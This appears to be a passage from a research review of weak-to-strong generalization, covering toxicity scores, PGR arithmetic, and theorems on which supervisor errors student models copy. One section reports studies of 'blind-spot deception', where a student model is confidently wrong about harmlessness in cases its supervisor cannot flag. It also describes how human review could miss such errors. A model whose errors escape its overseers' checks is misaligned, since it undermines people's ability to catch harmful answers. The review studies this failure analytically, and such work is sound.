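This loss contains no term for toxicity. The student can learn to avoid insults only because the supervisor's continuations contain few of them. If the student imitated the supervisor exactly, its text would be as toxic as the supervisor's on average. The students in the fairness experiment similarly reproduced their supervisor's gap between the sexes.

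The sentences come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a dataset that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built from web pages linked on Reddit. They sorted sentences into four equal ranges of toxicity and drew 25,000 from each, because a random sample would contain few toxic sentences. They then cut each sentence into two halves of about 12 tokens, each with its own toxicity score.

The scores come from Perspective API, an online service by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It rates a text between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that people are more likely to find the text so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they would leave a discussion. Researchers often count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

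### Recalculating the performance gap

| Model | Mean toxicity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.259 |
| Student | 0.222 |
| Ceiling | 0.200 |

The usual formula for PGR also works when lower scores are better, because the numerator and the denominator are then both negative:

PGR = (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = (−0.037) / (−0.059) ≈ 0.63

Ye and colleagues use the same formula, but their results table gives a PGR of 0.373. That number is the share of the gap that the student left open:

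(0.222 − 0.200) / (0.259 − 0.200) = 0.022 / 0.059 ≈ 0.373

The two shares add up to 1, so the student closed almost two thirds of the gap, more than the printed figure suggests.

The gap is small, though, and the paper reports no error bars. Scores for individual continuations vary a lot, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 for the human-written ones in the dataset. If the models' scores vary as much, a test with 100 continuations per model would give a standard error of about 0.04 for the difference between two models, which is as large as the student's lead over its supervisor. With 1,000 continuations, the standard error would be about 0.013, so the student's lead would be clear, but its distance from the ceiling and the PGR would still be uncertain.

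A mean can also hide the worst cases. Ten continuations that all score 0.22 have the same mean as nine that score 0.15 and one that scores 0.85, but only the second set contains a continuation most readers would call toxic. Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest score rather than the mean.

### GPT-2 was less toxic to begin with

GPT-1 and GPT-2 were trained on different text, which may explain the result better than their sizes do. The table compares GPT-1 with the smallest GPT-2, before any fine-tuning. The last two rows cover non-toxic prompts.

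| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 124 million |
| Pretraining text | Books | Web pages |
| Share of that text rated toxic | 9.1% of sentences | 4.3% of documents |
| Highest score in 25 continuations, on average | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 60% | 48% |

GPT-1 and the smallest GPT-2 are almost the same size, and size seems to matter little here. Gehman and colleagues found an average highest toxicity score of 0.51 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.50 for a version with 355 million parameters. A GPT-2 student therefore starts out less toxic than a GPT-1 supervisor mainly because it was trained on different text, and it could keep this advantage whatever it learns from the supervisor's labels.

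The labels probably matter too. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents with very low toxicity scores, and the model's average highest toxicity score fell from 0.51 to 0.37. Training on highly toxic documents instead raised it to 0.69. Since a model's toxicity follows the text it trains on, a supervisor that writes politely should make its student more polite.

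To separate the two influences, researchers could measure GPT-2's mean toxicity before it trains on the supervisor's text. If it already scored 0.222, the training would not have changed it. They could also use a small GPT-2 to supervise a larger one, since both were pretrained on the same text. To test whether the student inherits low toxicity, they could train one GPT-2 on continuations from a detoxified GPT-1 and another on continuations from an ordinary GPT-1.

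### What the continuations look like

Ye and colleagues print continuations of two prompts, one about motion sickness in virtual reality and one about corruption in Greece.

| Prompt | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 0.505 | 0.455 | 0.014 |
| Greece | 0.493 | 0.304 | 0.082 |

In the first example, the student closed only about a tenth of the gap, and in the second a little under half. The ceiling's continuations read like ordinary news articles, while the student's start sensibly and then become incoherent. Both of the student's continuations contain the phrase "s wife, and i will be a new york city", followed by a mention of a black knight.

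GPT-1 writes only in lower case, and so does the student for most of these two passages, although GPT-2 normally uses capitals. The student seems to have learned its supervisor's broken style along with its choice of words. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they point to a problem with measuring toxicity alone. Incoherent text is rarely insulting, so a model can lower its toxicity score by writing worse. Gehman and colleagues checked for this by measuring how well each detoxified model predicted ordinary web text. The model trained on non-toxic documents did only slightly worse than the original. The same check on the student would show whether it became more polite or just less coherent.

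### One scorer for training and testing

Perspective's scores determine which continuations in the dataset count as low in toxicity, and Perspective also graded the models trained on them. A model can therefore score well by learning Perspective's mistakes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found this kind of circularity in some of the field's most influential datasets and methods.

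Perspective's mistakes affect some people more than others. In an early test by Jigsaw itself, Perspective gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. It also tends to overrate the toxicity of text in African American English. A student trained on text that Perspective rates as harmless may learn to avoid both the dialect and any mention of being gay, which would improve the student's toxicity score on Perspective.

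Perspective is also less reliable on text written by models. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 continuations for toxicity by hand. They agreed with Perspective on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the continuations, and the correlation between their judgements and its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The correlation may well be lower for text as garbled as the student's.

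Researchers disagree about what a toxicity score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, unlike almost any real collection. So on their view, a fall from 0.259 to 0.222 doesn't mean that 3.7 fewer texts in a hundred are toxic.

The scores have also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model behind them, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The same real continuations averaged 0.28, down from 0.38 in 2020, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The 0.10 drop in the average is larger than the pilot's gap of 0.059 between supervisor and ceiling.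 Such changes would not affect the pilot's comparison if Ye and colleagues scored all three models' output at about the same time, but their means are not reliably comparable with those of older or newer studies. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all texts for every comparison and publishing the date.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw processed access requests only until February. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to use Perspective to score a new student's continuations, so repeating the pilot with current models will require another scorer. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts from 77 datasets. They recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose version stays fixed.

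### Recognising unsafe prompts

The student gained much less in the second task.

| Model | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.725 |
| Student | 0.750 |
| Ceiling | 0.863 |

PGR = (0.750 − 0.725) / (0.863 − 0.725) = 0.025 / 0.138 ≈ 0.181

If the scores are shares of correct answers, a 2.5-point lead is hard to tell from chance. If each model were tested on a separate sample of prompts, researchers would need about 2,400 per model for the lead to be statistically significant. Testing both models on the same prompts would reduce this number, because some of the chance variation would cancel out.

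Ye and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write safe prompts, which may have made the task easier than it sounds. The examples they print are formulaic, and many begin with "Discuss", "Describe" or "Explain", such as "Discuss the role of humor in coping with life's challenges." If the unsafe prompts came from elsewhere and sound more like ordinary requests, a model could separate the two kinds by style while learning little about what makes a prompt unsafe.

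The printed answers also show how weak the models were. The ceiling model refused an unsafe prompt about how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos. The supervisor's answer thanked its parents, and the student's answer said it had nobody to thank. Both answers are harmless, but nothing in them suggests that either model recognised the request as unsafe.

Ye and colleagues also tried choosing the labels by vote. The scores rose, but PGR fell from 0.181 to 0.174. PGR can fall while scores rise because it measures where the student lies between the supervisor and the ceiling, and voting also improves the supervisor. The second row below illustrates this with invented figures, keeping the ceiling at 0.863.

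| Labels | Supervisor | Student | Student's lead | Gap to close | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.181 |
| By vote (invented) | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.020 | 0.115 | 0.174 |

The student improves by 1.8 points and the supervisor by 2.3. With a fixed ceiling, PGR falls whenever the supervisor's distance from the ceiling shrinks proportionally more than the student's. Here the supervisor's distance shrinks by 17% and the student's by 16%, so PGR falls. Voting is still the better choice for a developer who wants the best student.

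Voting may help supervisors more than students because students can already filter out some of the supervisor's errors, as the linear students that Li and Cai studied do. If a vote removes only those errors, it improves the supervisor without improving the student.

### Confident errors about harmlessness

Newer studies use larger models, and the task is to pick the less harmful of two answers. Jeon and colleagues found a small gain over the supervisor in their test of harmlessness. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, looked for cases where the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure, so the supervisor can't give a warning. According to Osooli and colleagues, *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2025) had already reported failures of this kind and proposed training through models of intermediate size to reduce them.

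A Llama model with 3 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. The researchers used two datasets of human comparisons between pairs of answers: PKU-SafeRLHF, for which they treated the safer answer as correct, and the harmlessness judgements collected by Bai and colleagues. From each dataset, they took 5,000 pairs to train the supervisor, 5,000 for it to label and 5,000 for testing.

They trained each of the two models in one of two ways, giving four pipelines. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to write the preferred answers. In reinforcement learning, a separate model first learns to predict which answers are preferred, and the main model then learns to write answers that it rates highly. This method is called RLHF when the preferences come from people and RLAIF when they come from an AI model, here the supervisor.

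To measure confidence, Osooli and colleagues compared how probable a model finds the two answers:

confidence = σ(average log-probability per token of the better answer − the same for the worse answer)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero becomes 0.5. Confidence falls to 0.25 when the tokens of the worse answer are typically three times as probable as those of the better one. The researchers call an error "blind-spot deception" when the student's confidence is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75. They don't claim that the student intends to deceive anyone.

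The table gives the share of the student's errors that were of this kind.

| Supervisor trained by | Student trained by | PKU-SafeRLHF | Bai and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SFT | RLAIF | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| RLHF | SFT | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| RLHF | RLAIF | 45.7% | 7.3% |

The share was higher when the student's confidence varied more. Across the eight cases, the rank correlation between the two was 0.93 (1 would mean identical order), and it was 0.89 without the extreme case of 45.7%. Osooli and colleagues suggest using this variance as an early warning, but they call the result exploratory and have not tested whether reducing the variance would prevent errors.

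The correlation is less informative than it looks, because the students were hardly better than guessing. They preferred the worse answer in 47% to 56% of the 5,000 test pairs. For a model that guesses, the share of confident errors depends only on how widely its confidence is spread. If the confidence always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, no error can be a confident one. If it is spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of the errors will have a confidence below 0.25. The student in the extreme case had a variance of 0.088, close to the 0.083 of such an even spread, and 48.6% of its errors were confident ones on which the supervisor was not confidently right. (A supplementary table lists a much narrower spread for this student, but its rows appear to be in reverse order.)

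The supervisors' labels may have been no better than guesses either. Osooli and colleagues report how the supervisor's confidence in the answer people preferred varies with its confidence in the answer it chose as its label. If the labels always agreed with people's judgements, the two would be identical and their correlation would be 1. The published figures imply correlations between about −0.03 and 0.04, as would be expected if the labels agreed with people about half the time, in which case a student could learn nothing about harmlessness from them.

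These measurements are also weak evidence of how harmful the models' own answers are. A model can assign a fairly high probability to a harmful answer that researchers supply, yet never write one itself. Jeon and colleagues judged the answers that students wrote, which is closer to what matters to users.

One comparison is still useful because it doesn't depend on how accurate the models were. On Bai and colleagues' data, both RLAIF students made many confident errors, but their supervisors differed in how confident they were on those cases. Among the student's confident errors that the supervisor did not confidently get right, the SFT-trained supervisor was unsure in about two thirds, while the RLHF-trained supervisor was confidently wrong in about three quarters. The RLHF-trained supervisor's student followed it much more closely, with a correlation of about 0.9 between their confidence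 scores on the transfer set, compared with about 0.5 for the SFT pair. A developer could catch some of the SFT-supervised student's errors by having a person review every case where the student is sure and the supervisor is not. This check would miss most of the RLHF-supervised student's confident errors, because the two models agree.

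## Which of the supervisor's errors the student copies

Students usually copy some of their supervisor's errors and correct others. In simplified settings, theorists have shown that a student copies the errors it can represent and drops the rest. Their theorems mostly concern average error, so applying them to fairness, robustness or privacy usually requires further inference.

### Errors within and outside the student's reach

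Suppose a supervisor scores essays and makes two unrelated mistakes. It adds 1 point if the sentences are long and subtracts 1 if they are short. It also adds or subtracts 1.73 points depending on whether the number of commas is odd or even. Its average squared error is 1² + 1.73², or about 4.

A student trained on these scores has a feature for sentence length but none for whether the number of commas is odd or even. Among essays with the same feature values, the comma mistakes cancel out, so the student doesn't learn them. It does learn the sentence-length mistake in full, because nothing in the scores separates that mistake from the task.

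supervisor's error (4) = copied part (1) + dropped part (3)

The student's error is therefore 1. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the general result:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, which is 3 here. The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student's predictions are the closest it can get to the supervisor's labels, and the student could also produce the true answers, so the three form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student's predictions.

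The theorem requires squared loss, unlimited transfer data and a student that can represent the true answers exactly. The functions available to the student must also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is available too. The set is convex when researchers train only the last linear layer of a model.

The student also copies the supervisor's omissions. If the supervisor ignores the quality of an essay's argument, the student learns to ignore it too, even if it could have recognised good arguments. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives this limit for linear regression, where anything missing from the supervisor's features caps the student's performance, even if the student could have learned it from true labels.

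The amount of transfer data matters too. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied linear regression with a student no more expressive than its supervisor. The student did better than the supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels. With fewer it learned too little, and with more it copied the supervisor's noise. The gains can be large for one kind of two-layer network, where Oliveira and Paquette found that the student's error can scale as the square of the supervisor's. Cutting the supervisor's error tenfold would then cut the student's a hundredfold.

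### Using misfit to choose a student

Charikar and colleagues tested their result on three datasets of molecular properties, such as solubility. They built the student on a 12-layer pretrained model of molecules and the supervisors on eight much smaller ones. For each dataset, they trained one student per supervisor, then picked the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit was lowest.

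| Dataset | Error of the student picked | Lowest error among the eight students |
|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule identified the best student on two of the three datasets. In all 24 cases, the student's error was higher than the maximum given by the formula, which was sometimes negative, an impossible value for a squared error. Because the datasets are finite and the student's features imperfect, misfit predicted the ranking of students better than it predicted the size of the gain.

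Disagreeing with a supervisor also helps only if the student has the better features. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, the amount of disagreement matched how much accuracy the student lost instead of how much it gained. The same happened without a swap when they pretrained both models on very little data, because the smaller model, which was the supervisor, then had the better features.

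Most of the Pythia experiments involve classification, which the theorem does not cover. For classification, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a weaker result in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, but it can be higher or lower.

### How correct labels outweigh wrong ones

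According to Lang and colleagues, a student has trouble copying a wrong label when similar texts have correct ones. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one film review but correctly labels many paraphrases of it. A student that gives similar texts the same answer can't copy that wrong label without getting many of the paraphrases wrong. The same argument applies to reviews the supervisor leaves unlabelled, provided enough similar reviews have correct labels.

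To test this, the researchers used a crude supervisor on IMDb film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The student was a linear classifier that used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. The table shows the student's worst figures from five training runs.

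| True class | Rule's error where it gives a label | Student's error on the same reviews | Student's error where the rule gives no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones. Lang and colleagues also measured how well the mislabelled reviews in each class connect to correctly labelled ones through paraphrases. The score was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, which fits the difference in results.

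Which errors the student copies also depends on its features. A student that only counts words could give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative one and every other word zero. It would then match the supervisor's labels perfectly, so it would not improve on the supervisor.

### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

Li and Cai dropped the assumption that the student can represent the true answers exactly. For a student that fits the labels as closely as its features allow, they start from an exact formula:

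student's error = ceiling's error + copied part of the supervisor's error

The student therefore beats its supervisor only if the part of the supervisor's error that it drops is larger than the ceiling's error. Li and Cai illustrate this with two worlds. In both, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 and the ceiling has an error of 2.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
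| Part the student drops | 4 | 1 |
| Part the student copies | 1 | 4 |
| Student's error | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Measured by squared error, PGR is 0.67 in the first world and −0.33 in the second. The supervisors are equally accurate, but training a student on their labels is worthwhile only in the first world.

A less accurate supervisor can produce a more accurate student if the student copies less of its error. Suppose the student's ceiling contributes an error of 2. A supervisor with an error of 10 then produces a student with an error of 3 if the student copies 1 of the 10, while a supervisor with an error of 3 produces a student with an error of 5 if the student copies all 3. In Li and Cai's simulations of many supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they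 were concentrated in some. All their experiments use synthetic data, so it is unclear how often this happens with language models.

You can't always tell from unlabelled data which supervisor to use. Li and Cai give two cases where the labels are the same but the true answers differ. The table lists the errors in each case.

| | Supervisor's error → student's error, case 1 | Supervisor's error → student's error, case 2 |
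|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A | 3.25 → 4.25 | 11.25 → 8.25 |
| Supervisor B | 11.25 → 8.25 | 3.25 → 4.25 |

Each trained student is also the same in both cases, so a developer without true labels can't tell whether a given student has improved on its supervisor. Any method for deciding this is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

Li and Cai also give a method that uses n true labels to choose weights for m supervisors. Its expected excess error, compared with the best possible weights, is at most v · (m − 1)/n, where v is an upper limit on the mean square of the true answer. With three supervisors, v = 1 and 100 true labels, the expected excess is at most 0.02, regardless of how many features the student has.

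### Differences between groups

The average error can fall while one group's error rises sharply. Suppose a supervisor predicts incomes in thousands of dollars, 90% of people belong to a majority group, and the student's features contain no information about group membership. If the supervisor overestimates one group's incomes by 10, the student can't reproduce the difference between groups, so it learns the average mistake and applies it to everyone. The table gives squared errors before and after weak-to-strong training in this invented example.

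| Group the supervisor overestimates | Average error | Majority's error | Minority's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 → 81 | 100 → 81 | 0 → 81 |
| Minority | 10 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 100 → 1 |

The misfit and the gain in average error are both 9 in each row, as the theorem predicts. But the minority's error rises by 81 in the first row and falls by 99 in the second. Each student has equal errors on the two groups, as in the theorem on minority shares. If the student could recognise the groups, it would copy the supervisor's errors on both unchanged.

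The student corrected the rule's errors on the film reviews unevenly. The rule's error rates on the two classes differed by 22 percentage points, and the student's differed by about 31. The classes are not social groups, but a student could plausibly widen a gap between social groups in the same way if its supervisor's mistakes on one group were harder to correct.

The true labels in Adult don't satisfy demographic parity, so labels that do are partly wrong, and the theory treats a fairness regulariser's effect on the labels as another error. The census records given to the Pythia student include each person's sex, so the student can represent this deliberate error and should copy it. This is an inference from theorems about squared error, but it agrees with the finding that students of fairer supervisors were also fairer.

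### Altered and unfamiliar inputs

The misfit theorem compares models on inputs like those in the transfer set. Two models can agree on all of these inputs and still differ on altered versions, as in the toy example of clean and altered film reviews. In that example, the misfit on clean reviews is zero, so the theorem predicts no gain on them. It does not apply to the altered reviews.

Lang and colleagues' result assumes that the student is already robust to some degree. One version assumes that, for most texts, the student gives the same answer to the text and to most of its paraphrases. Even then, every text could have some paraphrase that the student answers wrongly, so the guarantee offers little protection against an attacker who searches for one.

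For unfamiliar inputs, there is a direct result on how a supervisor's bias reaches its student. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, studied a teacher that has true labels for one kind of input and a student that needs to predict well on another. "Bias" here means any systematic error, whether or not it affects a social group. In ordinary training, the student matches the teacher's predictions on the new inputs and copies this bias. Their alternative uses the teacher to estimate the student's errors:

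1. The student makes predictions for the teacher's original data, and researchers compare them with the true labels to find its errors.
2. They train the teacher to predict these errors.
3. The teacher estimates the student's errors on the new inputs, and the student corrects its predictions accordingly. The process then repeats.

Suppose the right answer is 8 and the teacher's estimates are always half the true value. A student that matches the teacher answers 4. With the new method, the teacher estimates the student's error, and the student adds that estimate to its answer. A student that starts at 0 is wrong by 8, so the teacher estimates an error of 4 and the student moves to 4. It is now wrong by 4, so the teacher estimates 2 and the student moves to 6. The next two rounds bring it to 7 and then 7.5. The teacher is as biased as before, but its bias matters less as the student's remaining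 error shrinks.

Yamamoto and Wainwright constructed a family of regression problems and proved that a matching student's error on them never falls below a fixed level, however much labelled data the teacher has and however carefully researchers tune the student. They also proved that the new method's error falls towards zero at the fastest rate any method can achieve. In one case with no shift in the inputs, a thousand times as much data makes the error about a hundred times smaller. The teacher and student use the same features in these problems, so the student can reproduce the teacher's bias in full.

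The pattern also appeared in simulations with small neural networks. When the teacher had only two hidden units, the matching student's error levelled off while the other student's kept falling. Yamamoto and Wainwright report that experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class set of photographs, also support the theory.

The method needs the true labels throughout the student's training, so it is not weak-to-strong training in the usual sense. It also pulls the student towards the true labels, which would probably undo both the supervisor's mistakes and its fairness correction on Adult.

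### Memory of training data

None of these error theorems limits what a student reveals about particular training texts. Two students can have the same average error on new emails even if only one has memorised a phone number. The post-processing rule does give a guarantee for the supervisor's data, whichever errors the student copies, but that guarantee depends on how developers trained the supervisor.

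If the supervisor has no such guarantee, the student may copy private details in its labels as it copies errors, since a private detail also reflects one training example rather than the task. This would be another reason to expect larger students to leak more. More transfer data might also increase leakage, because in Zeinalpour and Najafi's model the supervisor's noise comes from the particular examples it trained on, and a student with too many labels copies that noise. Nobody has proved that private text behaves this way, and the noise in a linear regression is very different from a memorised email.

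### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Calibration matters for trustworthiness because people may rely on a model's confidence when deciding which answers to check. It is also a property for which weak-to-strong training has a theorem of its own. For a task with two possible answers, the result of Yao and colleagues amounts to:

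student's calibration error ≤ supervisor's calibration error + √(1 − e^(−d))

The calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. The number d is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, which measures how much they disagree and is zero when they always agree. There is also a matching lower limit, so a student that closely imitates its supervisor ends up about as well calibrated as the supervisor.

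The limits are loose unless the models are nearly identical. If the supervisor's calibration error is 0.05 and d is 0.01, the square root of d is 0.10, so the student's calibration error could be anywhere from 0 to 0.15. If d is 0.0001, the range is 0.04 to 0.06.

Yao and colleagues then trained Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and four sizes of GPT-2, to pick the more harmless of two answers. Larger students tended to be less well calibrated. As the supervisor grew, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose, although its accuracy improved. A possible reason, according to the theory, is that a larger supervisor may be less well calibrated, while a smaller one disagrees more with the student.

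The researchers also trained students for more passes through the data, using the smallest model in each family as the supervisor. These supervisors were well calibrated, with calibration errors of 0.049 for Pythia and 0.042 for GPT-2. With longer training, the students' calibration improved towards the supervisor's level, but their accuracy fell. The largest GPT-2 student eventually dropped below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. A developer who stops training early to keep a student more accurate than its supervisor may therefore get a model whose confidence is less reliable than the supervisor's.
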